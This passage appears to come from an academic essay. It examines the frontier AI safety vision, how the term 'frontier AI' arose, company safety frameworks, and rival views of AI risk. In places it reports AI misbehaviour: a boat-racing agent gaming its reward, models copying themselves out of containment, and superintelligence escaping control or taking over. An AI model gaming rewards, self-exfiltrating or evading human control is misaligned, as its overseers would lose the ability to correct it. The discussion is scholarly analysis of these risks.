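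*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the argument on which the fear of losing control depends. As AI systems become more capable, they will increasingly pursue long-term goals without supervision. Those goals may differ from what the developers intended, because training rewards an imperfect measure of what people want. In 2016, for example, a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Almost any long-term goal also gives a system a reason to gather resources, so a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could come into conflict with people.

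Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for concentrating on the most capable models. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Developers cannot reliably stop people misusing a model after release. Models can also spread quickly, and anyone with a copy can get around the safeguards. The proposal therefore covers models that *could* have dangerous abilities, since most of the precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. It would leave specialised systems to narrower laws, even alarming ones. For example, when researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

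*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a practical reason. Only a few firms build frontier models, so a government can supervise them without first hiring many experts.

If all goes well, people avoid the disaster and still get the benefits, such as cheaper medical and legal services, teaching suited to each pupil, and help with climate change and pandemics. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, match the safeguards to the risk, and monitor it after release. Governments would set standards, demand information and punish violations, perhaps through licensing, because Anderljung and colleagues doubt that self-regulation would be enough. They also write that the risks of current AI systems "should be urgently addressed", and they present frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy, so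 the vision as written does not require neglecting other concerns.

### How "frontier AI" became a category of risk

The word "frontier" used to suggest discovery. Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) searched dictionaries and news databases for the phrase "frontier AI" and found that people began to use it around 2018. None of the early examples concerned catastrophe. Several came from Chinese news sources, including a report that China's science minister wanted to train experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article it found, from 2019, was about medicine.

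The meaning of "frontier AI" changed within a few months in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues published their definition on 6 July. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The British government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, as Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported. The government's announcement defined the term in nearly the same words as a July blog post by three of the researchers behind the proposal. In November "frontier AI" was the subject of an international summit at Bletchley Park.

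Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation, complained before the summit that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term. He was wrong about who coined it, since the term was older and most of the researchers who gave it its new meaning worked elsewhere. But his complaint about the agenda does not depend on the term's origin, and how quickly four companies adopted the term gives that complaint some support.

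"Frontier" still has two meanings. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by how dangerous they could be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* uses a relative definition, which covers general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Once better models have been in wide use for that long, a model that could help someone make a weapon no longer counts as frontier under the second definition, though it is just as dangerous. The relative definition will always cover a small group of leading firms, while the danger-based one could eventually cover hundreds of developers. When California asked for comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), some readers were confused by "frontier AI" and its near-synonyms, and LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that writers often use such terms interchangeably.

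Some supporters of the vision chose the word "frontier" deliberately. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a forum post for people who want to influence governments, says the word is well received in Washington, where it recalls John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier". The post also warns that the word may make speakers sound sympathetic to industry and that models behind the frontier can be dangerous too, and it reports that one person associated the word with colonial expansion.

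### The community behind the vision

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people who developed much of this vision in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture, an idea developed by the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, is the set of habits and arrangements a field uses to decide what counts as knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where the group worked, Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping circles have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its members share an interest in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the distant future should count heavily in decisions today) and threats to humanity's survival.

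In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the group began by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The group then looked at the community's careers advice, online discussions, research and contests, and identified four ways the community grows and produces knowledge.

The first is careers advice and web forums. The website 80,000 Hours recommends working on problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and lists relevant jobs, including posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. On the forums, researchers publish work without peer review and others quickly build on it. A student can learn about the ideas in a campus reading group, take a job at an AI company and keep contributing to the same discussions for years.

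Forecasting is the second. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, give people something definite to argue about and make a distant event easier to plan for. Research papers then turn the moral concern into technical problems that computer scientists recognise. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) had already named forecasting and "value alignment" (matching an AI system's objectives to human ones) as the typical work of AI safety, at a time when the field did not have its own conference.

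Prize competitions are the fourth mechanism. In 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates about AI. Paying people to disagree with the sponsor is unusual and commendable, but the sponsor still chooses the question and the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues explain well how a small group could train newcomers and agree on problems without much help from universities. They do not show that these practices are unique to AI safety, because they chose not to examine other communities in depth, and many fields have job boards, prizes and favourite books. They were also likely to find effective altruists because they started from one fund's grants.

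The community made little direct reply to the study. The few comments under one forum post about it were mostly about how hard the abstract was to read. Members do defend some of the practices it describes, especially forecasting, which they see as a discipline that most campaigners lack. Other members complain that putting invented numbers into a simple model makes a guess look like research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* grants part of the criticism, suggesting that these researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Frazier (2024) considers the community's influence in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, written just after a group of US senators published a plan for AI. The plan made headlines for its focus on innovation but also contained a section on safeguarding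 against risks.

### Testing the definition

Researchers have already applied Jasanoff's concept to AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), for example, uses it to examine stories about AI risk. The evidence that the frontier safety vision meets the 2015 definition is stronger for some conditions than for others.

The vision is *collectively held* well beyond the circle that began it. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. But ministers who sign a declaration may not use it in later decisions, and it is even harder to show that the public shares the vision. Ahmed told Overthink that organisations in the AI safety community commission polls on whether AI will kill us all and pass the results to journalists and officials. A high figure would show that people share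 the fear, but not that they see testing frontier models as the answer. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, but calls the ideas "pretty niche". If both are true, the vision is far more prominent than the number of people who hold it would suggest.

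Companies' frontier safety frameworks are the best test of whether the vision is *institutionally stabilised*. A framework is a written policy for dealing with catastrophic risks from a company's own models. Ideally, the company names a warning sign, such as a model giving real help with a biological weapon, and the protection it must have in place if that sign appears. If it cannot provide the protection, it pauses.

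Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54. Many companies say only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Several measure risk against what competitors are doing, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

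These scores measure companies' written promises, not how carefully they behave. The list of criteria is demanding and partly based on earlier work by one of the same researchers. Even so, a dozen rival firms have written the vision into policy, and laws in the European Union and California now refer to these policies, which makes them harder to abandon. The policies may not restrain a company when restraint becomes expensive, because the company usually decides for itself when to pause and can rewrite its policy.

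The vision has had ample *public performance*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Another open letter, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

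The summits were performances too, but the vision's supporters did not control them. The day before the Bletchley meeting, Stilgoe and others held a fringe event on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate. The French hosts called their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

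The vision is clearly linked to *science and technology*, because it makes no sense without AI and its supporters want much more research. One example is scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In a method called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer alone decides which system argued better. Researchers can test such methods on a subject that the model knows better than the supervisor but less well than an expert, and then ask the expert how well the supervisor did.

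### Borrowings from nuclear policy

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies use them. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June that he favoured the idea of such an agency. The IAEA's founders wanted it to spread nuclear technology as well as inspect it, but proposals for an AI version mostly focus on inspection.

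Inspectors would find AI harder to monitor than uranium, because uranium is difficult to enrich and can be weighed, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The nearest equivalent to uranium is computing power. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using it as a first way to identify frontier models, but note that better data and algorithms can produce strong models with less computing power. Nuclear engineers also learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on learning this way, because some of the feared harms would be irreversible.

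Some of the vocabulary is also familiar from nuclear policy. Anderljung and colleagues discuss "proliferation" and licences, and Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" to mean security that prevents a model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere. The frameworks also resemble the American state's promise to contain nuclear power, except that a private company makes the promise. AI companies did not necessarily take the idea from nuclear power. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biological laboratories, and the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used came partly from aviation and finance.

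### A disaster to avoid or a future to want

The definition requires a *desirable* future, but most of the frameworks, letters and declarations describe a disaster. To qualify, the vision must include a picture of the society worth protecting, as Austria's refusal of nuclear power did.

The heads of two AI companies have each described a desirable future. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman, in about a thousand words, promises that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now. Amodei's essay is ten times as long, and in it he imagines the end of most diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. He begins by explaining that he had avoided praising AI's benefits because AI companies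 that do so can sound like propagandists.

Barkett finds the same structure in both essays. Each man denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway, presents advanced AI as the next stage of history, mentions risks without changing his forecast, and describes a future in which companies like his own seem necessary. Barkett concludes that the pattern comes partly from the two firms' position, not just their leaders' personalities. Two essays are not much evidence for that, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared commercial interests may explain some of the similarity.

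The essays show that the people who warn of catastrophe also describe a future they want. But Altman says so little about risk that his essay could equally support the acceleration vision, in which restraint is the main danger. Both essays present safety mainly as a condition for reaching abundance.

Supporters outside the companies tend to describe the good future more vaguely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, on the danger that humanity might lose the ability "to create a valuable and worthwhile future". This leaves later generations to decide what that future should contain. But sceptical campaigners told Ahmed that safety advocates had a "monopoly on the future" because they had sold people a utopia, while the campaigners were explaining what was already going wrong.

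The vision therefore qualifies as desirable, but its supporters agree on the disaster they want to avoid, not on the future they want. Some of them want a future in which nobody builds superintelligence for a long time.

### Disagreements about what safe AI requires

The groups that share this fear want different things. Protest groups such as PauseAI want companies to stop building more powerful systems until somebody can show that doing so is safe. Anthropic and others want to keep building cautiously, with tests and safeguards at each stage. Many technical researchers, some at those same companies, think safety depends mostly on solving problems such as scalable oversight.

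Much of the argument over whether companies should keep building more capable AI depends on three questions. The first is whether lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones. If they will, building carefully is a way of learning. Otherwise, each new model is a gamble. The second is whether less careful developers would take the place of a company that stopped. The third is whether governments could enforce a halt across borders. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about whether to keep building because they answer these questions differently.

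Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that the writings that inspired Altman to found OpenAI also inspired some of the people who now want to stop it. The groups are not equally powerful. Ahmed told Overthink that the community is very divided over regulation and that those who want to stop development are not particularly well funded.

People can share an imaginary and still disagree about means, as promoters and regulators of nuclear power did in the United States. Disagreement about whether to build the technology at all, as in Austria, is more fundamental. Cautious building of frontier AI and an indefinite halt are probably better understood as separate visions, though their supporters share a fear. Company frameworks support only cautious building.

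The meaning of "AI safety" is itself in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field. The "Safety Conception" includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. The "Catastrophic Conception" restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which excludes philosophy and many proposals for regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers often endorse the Safety Conception when asked for a definition but follow one of the other two in practice. Wikipedia, for instance, defined the field broadly and then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks.

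Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad conception is the best one, partly because it explains why such varied research belongs together. Most technical safety work uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also expect the broad conception to prevent more harm, because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits instead of ruling some out in advance.

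The first reason is convincing. The second is close to true by definition, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the narrower fields with an imagined one that already ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. In practice, somebody has to weigh a small chance of an enormous disaster against a certain but smaller harm, and the two sides disagree about how to do that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher, but they do not argue for this at length. A supporter of the frontier safety vision could accept their definition and still spend most of the money on preventing catastrophe.

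Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains why such different groups can keep using the term "AI safety". Wang calls it a "boundary object", an STS term for something that several communities share but understand differently. The sociologists who introduced the concept had studied a natural history museum, where amateur collectors and professional zoologists worked with the same specimens for different purposes.

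Wang compares two American documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treated safety as protection from harms in ordinary use, including discrimination. A 2024 California bill, which the governor later vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard without meeting the other's. During the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman it showed. Wang takes this as a challenge to say whose safety the summit was about.

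If Wang is right, the spread of the term "AI safety" is weak evidence that the frontier safety vision has spread. A minister may praise AI safety while thinking of fraud or biased hiring software. References to frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control are better evidence, because these terms express more of the vision's content.

### Who holds the vision, and how firmly

Within the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the frontier safety vision is an imaginary in most respects. Members share it, perform it in public and organise their careers and research around it, although they disagree about the future they want. In the leading AI companies, the cautious-building version meets all five conditions at least formally. Institutional stability is the weak point because the frameworks are only a few years old, whereas South Korea's constitutional commitment to science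 for economic development survived the fall of the government that wrote it.

Some governments have adopted the vocabulary and set up institutions to match, but the tone changed in only 15 months between Bletchley Park and Paris, which suggests that the commitment depended a good deal on who was in office. For society as a whole, Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" fits better than "sociotechnical imaginary". Barkett similarly calls the two company essays part of an "imaginary-in-formation" because nobody has yet shown that the public has taken it up. A vanguard can still be very influential if it includes the people who build the technology and the officials who write the first rules for it.

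## The rival visions of AI risk

The frontier safety vision has several serious rivals. Some people think the urgent harms are already here, and others think the main danger is too much caution. Still others see AI as an ordinary technology, expect people to lose influence gradually rather than in one disaster, or worry mainly about which country gets ahead.

### Harms that already exist

The present-harms view starts with systems that employers, police forces and governments already use. Its supporters object to discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan gives the example of Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls.

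They want a future in which the people affected by a technology help decide whether to build it. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, involves communities in its research from the first idea to publication and thinks they should be paid for their work. It also defends their right to refuse harmful systems.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) describes the remedies favoured by AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. These include formal assessments of how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and investigations of particular cases. For example, the group found during regional elections in Germany that safeguards against election misinformation did not work properly for regional candidates.

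Their best argument is that a tiny change in an estimated probability can reverse the case for a project to prevent extinction. Many people who worry about extinction multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would affect, including everyone who might otherwise be born. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that a research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would save an expected million lives, far more than a hospital that is certain to save 10,000. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, the project would save an expected 1,000 lives, fewer than the hospital. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities. As Loi and colleagues point out, such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss.

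The argument works less well against people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely within their own lifetimes. They don't need to count future generations, because a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today already amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. They still have to explain how they arrived at the 1 per cent estimate.

Loi and colleagues also describe a route from present harms to catastrophe. In their account, human rights violations weaken democracy, and weak democracies cannot deal with threats to human survival because they fail to cooperate. They consider this route about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They accept that this complaint needs empirical research.

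### Restraint as the danger

The best-known statement of the acceleration vision is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He blames fear and overregulation for holding back growth, and would leave entrepreneurs and markets as free as possible. He wants a future in which intelligence and energy become ever more plentiful, each helping to produce more of the other. *The Stories We Govern By* quotes his belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology".

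The best argument for acceleration is that caution also harms people. If a rule delays a new medicine by five years, people die whom the medicine might have saved, and regulators seldom hear about them because nobody knows who they are. President Trump reasoned similarly when he complained about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

This is a good reason to consider the harm delay can do, but it doesn't show that delay always does more harm than going ahead. An irreversible disaster would also destroy the benefits Andreessen hopes for. He often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists", which makes it hard to see what evidence of harm could change his mind.

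### An ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages that people often confuse. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Most benefits and harms come in the later stages, which can take decades. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

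Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was useless for warning a doctor who had not yet noticed the infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor want a future in which people remain in control of AI and much of their work consists of supervising it. They worry most about inequality, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance and the decline of the free press. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further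 measurements resolved the uncertainty.

Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and secure browsers than on the model's refusal. They also fear that nonproliferation would create a monoculture, in which thousands of products depend on the same few models and one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread this way through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

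The strongest argument for this approach is that many of its measures would help no matter which view of AI risk is right. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more research on risks are useful against both fraud and superintelligence. However, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some measures are not useful against both. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but it would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to control.

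The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, rejected six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning its goals with theirs. Rapid technical progress does not settle this dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced quickly. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

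*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, also concedes that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Protection therefore has to come mostly from resilience, which the essay explains governments have neglected because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The American federal government is not known for doing these things well, which is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on ordinary government institutions.

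### Losing influence gradually

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses might each be survivable, but together they could damage elections, markets and public trust so badly that a modest crisis would cause all three to collapse.

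If this is right, people who care about extinction also have reason to care about present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, the harms that concern Gebru could contribute to the catastrophe Hinton fears. Governments would then need to track how social harms build up and interact, as well as test the most capable models. But Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds, and without them almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse.

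*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without a final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to resist.

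This could happen without any AI system rebelling. In the milder version, people could become richer, perhaps with a basic income from the state, while having less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worst version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was rich.

The best argument for taking this view seriously is that the danger it identifies would remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Competing companies could each act sensibly, using obedient systems, and still create an economy that nobody would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve people's ability to steer their societies. They call for research on how to measure and protect human influence, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

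Their argument depends on AI replacing most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep essential jobs supervising AI, people will also keep much of their bargaining power. Citizens could also vote to tax AI companies or to own a share of them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that any company or country that tried to keep people involved would lose ground to its competitors. That is plausible for companies but less clear for large countries, which can survive a good deal of inefficiency.

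### A contest between countries

People who see AI mainly as a matter of national security think the greatest risk is that an adversary will get ahead. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, is a small example. It argues that the West must keep control over AI's direction and must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. People with this view want friendly countries to set the terms. Their view resembles South Korea's early view of nuclear power, in which the main danger was falling behind.

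The best argument for this view is that a country that holds back alone may give up its influence without making anyone safer. But its rivals can reason the same way, and all of them may end up in a race that none wanted. O'Sullivan complains that talk of an arms race makes recklessness look patriotic and rules out cooperation in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that has it. However, they explicitly leave out military AI, which is what worries many national-security officials most.

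Fear of a rival can justify opposite policies. It can justify removing rules so that domestic companies move faster, which suits the acceleration vision. It can also justify export controls on computer chips and limits on who may use the best models, which many supporters of the frontier safety vision want for other reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the American export controls as modest but doubt that they can keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

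### Three manifestos compared

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev examined how visions of AI risk limit what governments consider doing. They chose one prominent text for each of three groups and compared the texts on four dimensions. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) represents critical scholars who focus on present harms.

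| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through technological growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI labs do not take the danger seriously enough | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share power, credit and pay |
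| Science and technology | AI takes over discovery and escapes human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and not building can be the right choice |
| Who can change the outcome | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Affected communities and grassroots movements |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion, in the last row, is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI offers a choice between a global "off switch" and disaster. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only route to prosperity. DAIR wants people to resist, but expects AI to reproduce existing injustices if they don't. All three give little attention to moderate options such as trial schemes, gradual rules or better ways to complain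 and get compensation.

The charge of determinism fits MIRI and Andreessen better than DAIR. DAIR's warning that injustice will continue unless people act is not fatalistic, because it implies that people can change the outcome. DAIR also leaves open which technologies communities will accept, so its remedy allows for many outcomes.

One text cannot represent a whole group, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge when they call their study a snapshot. MIRI, for example, wants to halt development, but many other supporters of the frontier safety vision do not. Manifestos are also written to rouse people, so they probably sound more absolute than the same organisations would in a meeting with officials.

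The study doesn't measure any effect on policy either. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in the policies of several governments, but say it is unclear how they got there and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. Officials may have borrowed the ideas from these groups or reached them independently. The study therefore shows that each text leaves out many options, but not that the texts led any government to ignore those options.

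They propose that governments watch what AI does in practice, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which updated its rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They recognise that an AI catastrophe might allow no second chance, and do not settle whether the nuclear comparison holds. Their proposal is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, so it is another vision in the dispute more than a neutral way of settling it.

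### Consultation responses and national strategies

The debate is more complex than three manifestos can show. Onur Bakiner, whose study Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. Respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. Different kinds of organisation also described their concerns differently, and many disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

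This is good evidence that no single vision had displaced all the others, at least among organisations with the time and staff to answer a consultation, but it does not show that the visions had equal influence. A government can receive hundreds of different opinions and follow only a few, much as American residents could comment on a nuclear plant but not question whether it was needed.

National strategies show more agreement. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. In a chapter of *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026), Richter, Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer explain this result by distinguishing narratives from imaginaries. The four countries told very similar *narratives* about AI, but their *imaginaries*, the futures they wanted and were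 putting resources into, differed sharply. The United States and South Korea had likewise agreed that nuclear power was coming but wanted it for different reasons.

Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a kind of lock-in. Once a government has promised great things from AI and spent money, it needs results to justify the spending, so it promises and spends more. This pressure comes from the promises themselves, whereas the lock-in that favoured light-water reactors came from experience, which made one design a safer choice for buyers. The study appeared in 2022, before governments set up institutions for frontier AI safety, so it cannot show whether fear of catastrophe has since weakened the belief that AI is inevitable.

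### How company visions absorb risk

The heads of AI companies often talk about danger and progress together. Barkett calls the treatment of risk in Altman's and Amodei's essays "qualified acknowledgment", because whenever the two men concede a risk, they also give a reason why people will overcome it.

Altman covers the dangers of AI in one general sentence, which ends by saying that the benefits are so great that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. On jobs, he writes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. The comparison makes anyone who worries about losing a job seem unable to see what is coming, and it leaves out how lamplighters supported themselves in the meantime.

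Amodei takes limits more seriously. He lists five things that could slow progress even with very powerful AI: the speed of the physical world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and says he is open to 1,000 years. Barkett argues that the list makes the forecast look carefully calculated when it rests mostly on guesses.

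Barkett tests whether a concession is sincere by asking whether it narrows the claims that follow. That is reasonable for a single essay, but the test is hard for Amodei to pass because he set out to write about benefits this time, and such an essay will naturally spend most of its length on them. A fairer test would include the company's other publications and, above all, its decisions about what to release.

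Even so, the essays show why company leaders are difficult to sort into camps. The same leader can use the language of frontier safety to explain why a careful company should build powerful AI, and that of acceleration to explain why it should do so soon. If the public hears both arguments from one person, talk of catastrophe may strengthen the promise of powerful AI instead of competing with it.

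### Which vision dominates, and where

Critics disagree about which vision is dominant. O’Sullivan writes that superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination". Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the superintelligence worldview dominates the discourse. Sheila Jasanoff said almost the opposite in an April 2024 podcast, published as the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?*: "the promise discourse tends to drown out the fear discourse, at least in America".

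Jasanoff gave two reasons. The first was that people describe the benefits of AI in detail but are vague about how it would cause extinction. The second was that Americans admire risk-takers and would rather pay for accelerators than brakes, which she compared with their habit of investing in production long before waste disposal. She recalled a meeting about nanotechnology at which someone asked whether bioethicists had ever told scientists to stop a line of research, and nobody could think of a case.

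Her complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, because some researchers have described specific dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Her point about brakes and accelerators is much stronger. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. O'Sullivan puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion, almost 40 times as much. The comparison is rough, because an investor expects a return and a charitable funder does not, and because AI companies also pay for safety research. But Microsoft is only one of many investors, so a fuller count probably wouldn't close the gap.

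American policy supports her less fully. In January 2025 Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which called on the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership". The order combines the promise of AI with national rivalry and leaves little room for fear of the technology itself. But state legislators had introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, and dozens passed. By 2026, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, the federal government had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and there were rumours of an order on testing models before release and even of licences for AI companies. The government was willing to restrain AI companies for some purposes, even while it promoted the industry.

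O'Sullivan cites the events at OpenAI in November 2023 as evidence of what happens inside a company when visions conflict. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop talk of saving humanity when it threatens profits. The case is weak evidence about safety because the board's stated complaint was about honesty, but it shows how little power the board had against the company's staff and main investor.

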